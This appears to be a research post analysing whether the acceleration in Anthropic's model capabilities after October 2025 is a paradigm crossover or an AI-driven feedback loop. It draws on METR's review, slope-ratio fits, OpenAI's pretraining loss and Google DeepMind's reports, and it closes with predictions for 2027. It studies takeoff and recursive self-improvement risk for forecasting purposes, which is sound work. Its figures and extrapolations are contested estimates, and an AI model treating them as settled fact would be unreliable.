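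| Evidence | Crossover under human research | Self-sustaining takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after the break | Jumps, then declines | Keeps rising |
| Timing | Can come before AI does much research | Follows a large rise in AI research labour |
| Spread across laboratories | Reaches each one that adopts the method | Strongest where AI does most of the research |
| Spread across tasks | Strongest where the method works best | Appears wherever better software helps |
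| Inputs | Growth rises by more than research input explains | AI labour explains the rise |

Watching how growth proceeds is the most direct test, but it can fail while the successor is still below its midpoint. In the earlier example, a successor with a ceiling of 100 keeps steepening for more than four years after it takes the lead, without any feedback. A feedback curve with the same initial slope and acceleration would reach infinity in 2.4 years, but the two are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, the successor's S-curve has gained 5.0 points and the feedback curve 5.3, a gap smaller than the noise in most AI measurements. After 18 months, the gains are 8.3 and 9.5.

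If the score were proportional to efficiency, plotting its logarithm would reveal the S-curve, because a logistic curve's growth rate always falls. But an index may behave more like the logarithm of efficiency. Its slope is then proportional to the growth rate g, so an S-curve on the index does imply rising growth while the slope is increasing.

Even a good fit to a feedback curve proves little, as British warships show. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating trend in warships. That accelerating trend pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, yet by many measures it took about forty years to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Fast growth in computing power can likewise make AI progress accelerate when r is below 1.

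Falling growth doesn't rule out feedback either. If r is below 1, AI could be doing all the research and producing a real speed-up that fades over time. A decline is evidence against a self-sustaining takeoff, but returns may have fallen only because the current paradigm is ageing, in which case its successor would restore them.

If performance growth jumps before AI does much research, AI labour cannot have caused the jump. The cause is harder to identify when AI research comes first, because a crossover also produces better models, which researchers then use more. The order can also be hard to establish, since a laboratory may rely on a model privately for months before outsiders know it exists.

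The contributions of people and AI also add together, so there may be no clear date when AI takes over. Christiano describes total output as x + y, where AI's part, y, grows faster than people's part, x. If AI's output doubles every year relative to people's, its share of the total takes 6.3 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and growth in the total speeds up gradually during that time. But the performance frontier follows whichever paradigm is ahead, so its slope can change abruptly.

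The share of research that AI does can also be a poor guide to how much it speeds research up. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Yudkowsky raised this point by asking whether slow journal editors would prevent a takeoff. Christiano answered that the relevant measure is the improvement in overall output after all such bottlenecks.

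Checking whether a speedup appears at several laboratories can help distinguish a crossover from a takeoff, because new methods often spread between laboratories. If several speed up soon after adopting the same method, even though they use AI in research to very different degrees, a crossover is the better explanation. But if a company keeps a successor method secret, only that company speeds up at first, which looks like feedback inside one company. Feedback can also spread, because developers sell access to their models and a rival's researchers can use them.

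The pattern of gains across tasks is similarly ambiguous. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and AI researchers also make their fastest progress on goals that a program can check. A crossover to reinforcement learning and a takeoff would therefore both produce large gains in mathematics and programming. A more general successor, like the one Byrnes expects, would improve performance on almost every task at once, as powerful feedback would also be expected to do.

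Progress on the older paradigm could help distinguish a takeoff from a crossover. AI systems that do research should be able to improve old methods as well as new ones, so feedback ought to speed up progress on both, while a crossover leaves the old method's curve unchanged. The comparison is difficult to make because developers usually stop working on the old method once it falls behind.

Accounting for inputs tests whether AI labour was large enough to cause the break. Over a short period around the break, when efficiency has hardly changed, the law of motion gives

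slope ratio = (rise in δ) × (rise in E)^λ

If λ is 0.5 and δ is constant, research input must quadruple for growth to double. If labour and computing power each have a weight of one half and computing power is fixed, labour must rise 16-fold. If AI added much less labour than that, the rest of the speed-up must have come from higher research productivity, for instance from a new paradigm. Christiano similarly suggests plotting progress in Go against research spending as well as time. He attributes much of the sudden improvement in Go to large laboratories taking over from individual programmers.

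The required increase depends heavily on λ. If λ is 1, the same doubling of growth takes only a fourfold increase in labour. Forethought's median is an eightfold speed-up from 900 times as much labour, which implies that doubling growth takes nearly ten times the labour if one power law covers the whole range. AI labour is also hard to count, because a thousand copies of a model contribute less than a thousand researchers if they all try the same bad idea.

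Even perfect accounting would leave one ambiguity if AI systems discovered the successor paradigm. Analysts would attribute the rise in research productivity to the new paradigm, although the paradigm itself came from automated research. Separating the effect of the paradigm from that of automated research would require knowing who proposed the idea, who chose the experiments, and whether people without AI would have found it at about the same time.

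## Was Anthropic's speed-up after October 2025 a crossover or a feedback loop?

Anthropic's speed-up was probably both a crossover and a feedback loop. It seems to have begun for reasons other than AI research labour, perhaps including a change of method like the one that improved OpenAI's models in 2024, and AI labour probably sustains much of it now. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Anthropic withheld most of the data that METR found informative, and one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the new pace will last.

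### The jump at Mythos

The question arose in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a family above its Opus line. Anthropic estimated that its AECI scores were rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it put the breakpoint.

A range that wide is typical when one strong model sits at the end of a record. Suppose the old trend rises m points a year and the last model lies J points above it. A line that leaves the trend τ years before that model and climbs to meet it has a slope ratio of

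1 + J / (m·τ)

With m = 15 and J = 6.5, for instance, the ratio is 1.87 if the break came six months before the model and 4.3 if it came 48 days before, even though the model's score is the same in both cases. A fit like this cannot distinguish a new trend from a single model that jumped ahead of the old trend.

Anthropic gave four reasons for not crediting AI with a twofold acceleration, mainly that the gains it could identify came from human research. In the law of motion, this makes the speed-up an increase in research productivity, δ, rather than in research input, E.

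Claude Opus 4.7 then fell back onto the old trend line. It set no record, so the frontier was unaffected, but it weakened the case for a general speed-up. If AI had made all of Anthropic's research faster, a later Opus model should have benefited too. But Mythos is larger than Opus, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and better software.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already criticised how Anthropic reasoned about this risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

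In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, but Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

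For its assessment, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees got access, which puts them on the same timeline as the public models.

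METR published the result on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

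The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's AECI scores, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it, 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only errors in each model's score. METR got the range from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

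The 1.4 suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The mix of tasks in the index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (those a model works through in many steps by itself) than Epoch AI's index. A method that works best on such tasks would raise AECI more than Epoch AI's index.

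*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Those factors and much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate are redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI had led people to run experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to program.

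### A jump, a steeper slope or both?

After a single jump, later models should lie on a line parallel to the old one, whereas after a lasting change of slope, they should move further and further away from it.

The public models alone fit a one-time jump fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could draw a step at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The newer internal models do not fit a one-time jump, and adding them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR relied on the same models in judging a lasting change of trend more plausible than a jump.

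But ruling out a jump alone does not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and fitted the two together. With the Sonnet models left out and the jump placed at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. The same problem affects the 2024 record, where fitting joined lines turns part of a level jump into extra slope.

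Better models take time to influence their successors, because researchers have to learn to use them and the next training run has to finish. dprkay therefore also tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available. That gives a ratio of 1.69. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace may now be about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

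This version of events is compatible with a feedback loop, since a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is itself an acceleration. It mainly changes how much of the past year's progress to extrapolate, because a company can introduce a larger model family only once, and the points it adds do not recur every year.

If AI is speeding up research in general, methods that predate the newest model family should improve faster too, and those behind the old Opus line have. Excluding the Mythos models, dprkay finds a recent trend of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 points a year along the Mythos line. The smaller models cannot keep gaining on the larger ones for long, so one of the two slopes must change.

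Besides feedback, distillation could explain the Opus models' gains. Anthropic may have trained them on outputs from Mythos, which would let them inherit part of the jump. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation because Claude Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line. The test therefore favours a broad speed-up, but the possibility of distillation makes it much weaker than a test of two methods that developed independently.

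### The same change arriving later

The best argument for a crossover comes from comparing companies. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by splitting the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer. The index's roughly twofold acceleration in 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models, came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not speed up that year. OpenAI then overtook its rivals, so for a while its trend was the frontier's trend.

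Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index even without internal models. Its rate of improvement also about doubled, with a roughly straight trend before and after. Anthropic had been improving a little faster than OpenAI before either break, so it is again a little faster now that both have had one, which let it catch up and take the lead. Because the two breaks were single speed-ups at separate companies rather than successive speed-ups of the frontier, the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace.

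nostalgebraist asks why the second break should need a different explanation from the first. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. The break at Anthropic could be the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later.

This is the envelope picture with companies in place of paradigms. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue, where OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose, the combined growth rate rose too, without either company having to grow faster. According to nostalgebraist, the individual curves for AI capability did bend, but the frontier can still mislead readers about when and how often they did.

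METR's results are partly consistent with this reading. Including other developers reduces the acceleration to 1.4, and METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before then was relatively slow, which makes the later increase look larger. The frontier on Epoch AI's index was still close to its reasoning-era trend line in October 2026, as one would expect if Anthropic had mostly caught up with a change that others had already made.

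The matching size of the two breaks is weak evidence, though, because two unrelated accelerations could easily both be near two. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2024 slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and METR's 95% interval for the second break runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended reasoning mode, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the break can't mark the start of reasoning training. Anthropic would have had to scale up that training much later than OpenAI did, or not apply it to a base model strong enough to benefit fully until late 2025. Either is possible. Data on Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning could settle the question, and METR has seen such data, but it isn't public.

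A second break at OpenAI would also count against the idea that each company speeds up only once. OpenAI's pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text after the first stage of training, shows such a break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to these data and finds that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

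Late adoption of reasoning training cannot explain a break in pretraining. Possible causes include a much larger training run, more or better code in the training text, a new design, and AI that speeds up research. A sevenfold change on this scale may not mean a sevenfold change in ability, and the public index has no matching break. The result shows that something new happened at OpenAI in 2026, but not that it was feedback. It is also weak evidence about Anthropic, whose break on AECI came about four months earlier.

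### From one cause to another

Under the law of motion, the cause could change without bending the trend line. METR could therefore be right both that AI was not the main factor in late 2025 and that it is now, even though the line after October 2025 is straight.

Suppose a new method doubles the pace of progress and nothing else changes. The boost fades as researchers use up the easier improvements. For progress to continue at 1.9 times the old pace, some other input has to grow.

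The amounts can be worked out from the example in which r is 0.8, with λ = 0.5, β = 0.625 and human research input growing by 0.5 log units a year. Assume that software and computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress and that computing power kept its pace. Software then has to go 2.8 times as fast as before to raise the total to 1.9. If research productivity rises 2.8-fold in October 2025 and the pace holds for a year, software efficiency grows by 1.12 log units. By then human research alone could sustain only

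2.8 × e^(0.5 × 0.5 − 0.625 × 1.12) ≈ 1.8

times the old pace of software. Overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before, not 1.9. AI labour would have to supply the rest, which is 56% of the acceleration, although it supplied none of it at the start.

The 56% is lower than METR's 80%. It depends on the exponents and assumes that AI labour filled the gap. A company could also fill the gap by continuing to spend heavily on the new method, which is probably how OpenAI's trend stayed straight after 2024. But the calculation shows that a crossover in late 2025 and a feedback loop in late 2026 are not rival explanations of the same event, because the crossover could have led to the feedback loop.

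Other evidence fits this order. Before October 2025, Anthropic's researchers were working with models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that November. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. AI can help a great deal with work it doesn't lead, so the February figure doesn't mean its contribution was near zero. But it does make a large contribution less likely in autumn 2025 than a year later.

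### How much faster would researchers have to be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows with both training compute and software. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must account for the whole acceleration. To do so, it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before (2.5 if software supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, 3 if it supplied half). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

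Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown faster, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required speed-up is around tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

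She means that each researcher speeds up, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. With λ at 0.5, it would take a hundred times as many staff to match this, because of crowding.

The calculation shows what must be true if AI caused the acceleration, but it isn't evidence that AI did. Someone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible can instead conclude that AI caused much less of the acceleration. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely at Anthropic. If that was right, AI alone could not have doubled the pace in the previous six months, which again points to another cause for the early part of the break.

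The direct evidence on productivity is poor. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treats it as very loose evidence. METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey partly because people are bad at judging how much faster a model makes them. A person can also feel much faster while waiting just as long for training runs to finish.

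METR's guess about AI's share lowers the requirement. If AI supplies 80% of the acceleration, the pace without it would now be 1.18 times the old one instead of 1.9. If software and computing power again each supplied half of the earlier progress, software would be improving 1.36 times as fast as before without AI and 2.8 times as fast with it. AI would then have roughly doubled the current pace of software research, which takes about a fourfold speed-up of labour if labour and experiments matter equally. Redwood Research doubted that figure for April, but it is easier to believe six months later, with better models.

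All of this assumes that computing power for experiments did not speed up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing them. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

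software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If experiment compute stayed on its old path, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double software progress. If labour and compute rose together, each would only have to double. Labour would then account for 55% of the speed-up on a log scale, and any contribution from hiring would bring AI's share below half. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is under 50%, not 80%.

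His argument depends on whether Anthropic did scale up its experiments this way. If it did, AI still started the process, because its help made the extra computing power worth buying. But a loop that runs through purchases of computing power is weaker than one that runs through software alone, because chips and money limit its speed and it would stop if computing power were held fixed.

### Must a sceptic believe in higher returns?

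Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that doubting AI's contribution to the speed-up should be less reassuring than it sounds. He splits the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Because progress at Anthropic has become faster, he concludes that at least one stage must be stronger than people thought. If AI did not supply much labour, then a given amount of research must yield more progress, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. A higher yield would mean that the last stage is stronger, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely once AI does automate research.

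The first half of the inference is sound. With research input unchanged, a higher growth rate must come from a higher δ or from different exponents. But only the exponents affect r, so a higher δ alone does not make a self-sustaining takeoff more likely.

A one-time rise in δ passes every test in Davidson's argument. In the same example, with a true r of 0.8 and no contribution from AI, research productivity has to rise 3.6-fold at the start for overall progress to average 1.9 times its old pace over the year as the boost fades. Software efficiency then grows by 1.12 log units while research input grows by 0.5, so an analyst who divides the first by the second gets an r of 2.2. Research did yield much more that year than anyone had expected, but the returns to further research have not changed, and automation at fixed computing power would still lead to progress that slows down.

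A rise in r would speed up progress more gradually. In the earlier example where r rises to 1.25 and growth does not jump at the break, software is improving only 9% faster a year later. A break this abrupt is therefore better evidence for a rise in δ or in research input than for a rise in r.

Part of Davidson's inference still holds. If research regularly produces new paradigms, breaks like this one are part of its long-run yield, and anyone who had assumed there would be no more should raise their estimate of that yield. If r is already above 1, a higher δ also makes everything that follows happen sooner. And δ and r could have risen together, since one year of data is not enough to rule that out. But a sceptic who attributes the break to a change of method need not expect an explosion.

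Davidson updates only moderately towards a feedback loop. He sees the strongest new evidence in the first stage, where roughly two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a lot of extra labour. He updates only slightly on the second stage. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps. But this does not test the view he finds more plausible, that fixed computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

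### Google DeepMind's two accounts

AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, as it does at Anthropic. But in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

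Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. AI might help a company finish and release models sooner without making each year's gain in capability any larger. The recent gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind may also have come after the October figures. The October statement carries more weight, though, because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while the interview offers a judgement about causes.

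If the October account is right, having AI write most of the code is not enough to speed up progress. This counts against simple versions of the feedback explanation, but not against versions in which Anthropic's AI also takes on research decisions or is simply better. It is also what we would expect if Anthropic's break came from a method that Google had adopted earlier or had not adopted at all. However, the company's index is internal, and a steady trend on it may not be comparable to one on AECI.

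### What each reading predicts for 2027

The explanations lead to different predictions for AECI between October 2026 and October 2027. The first row of the table continues the example in which research productivity rises 3.6-fold without any help from AI. In the second year, software would improve at an average of 2.0 times its old pace, and overall progress would average 1.5 times its old pace. This assumes that AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of efficiency.

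| Reading | Gain in AECI over the year | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| One-time rise in research productivity | About 22 points | The pace falls steadily |
| Reasoning training arrived late | About 29 points at first, then fewer | OpenAI gets no second boost from it |
| Jump at Mythos and a steeper slope | 27 to 29 points | New models stay on the Mythos line |
| Feedback that keeps growing | About 42 points if the pace doubles again | Smaller and older model lines speed up too |

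OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after 2024 instead of fading, which is a reason for caution about the first row. In the second row, the slowdown would come once reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of the training budget. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share is already so high that doubling it again may be impossible.

A gain of about 29 points would fit three explanations: a new method that arrived late and is still producing gains, a jump with a steeper slope, or AI labour that grows just fast enough to offset harder problems. A gain near 42 would be hard to explain without AI labour unless another new method arrived. A gain near 15 would mean that progress had returned to its old pace, and would suggest that AI had contributed much less than METR believes.

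Forecasts based on feedback are the most dramatic. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a milder extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. On 10 November the company said it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

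Even a second doubling would not show that r is above 1. While AI is still taking over research tasks from people, each new task it can do adds labour, so progress can accelerate for a time whatever the returns are. Continued acceleration would point to a self-sustaining takeoff only once AI does nearly all the research, and only after accounting for growth in computing power.

The public frontier provides a check that does not depend on Anthropic's internal data. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended at 14 points a year, reaches about 181 in October 2027. If the best models are close to that, the industry will still be on the trend that began in 2024, whatever happened inside Anthropic. If they are well above it, the frontier will have sped up a second time, and catching up will no longer be enough to explain Anthropic's speed-up.
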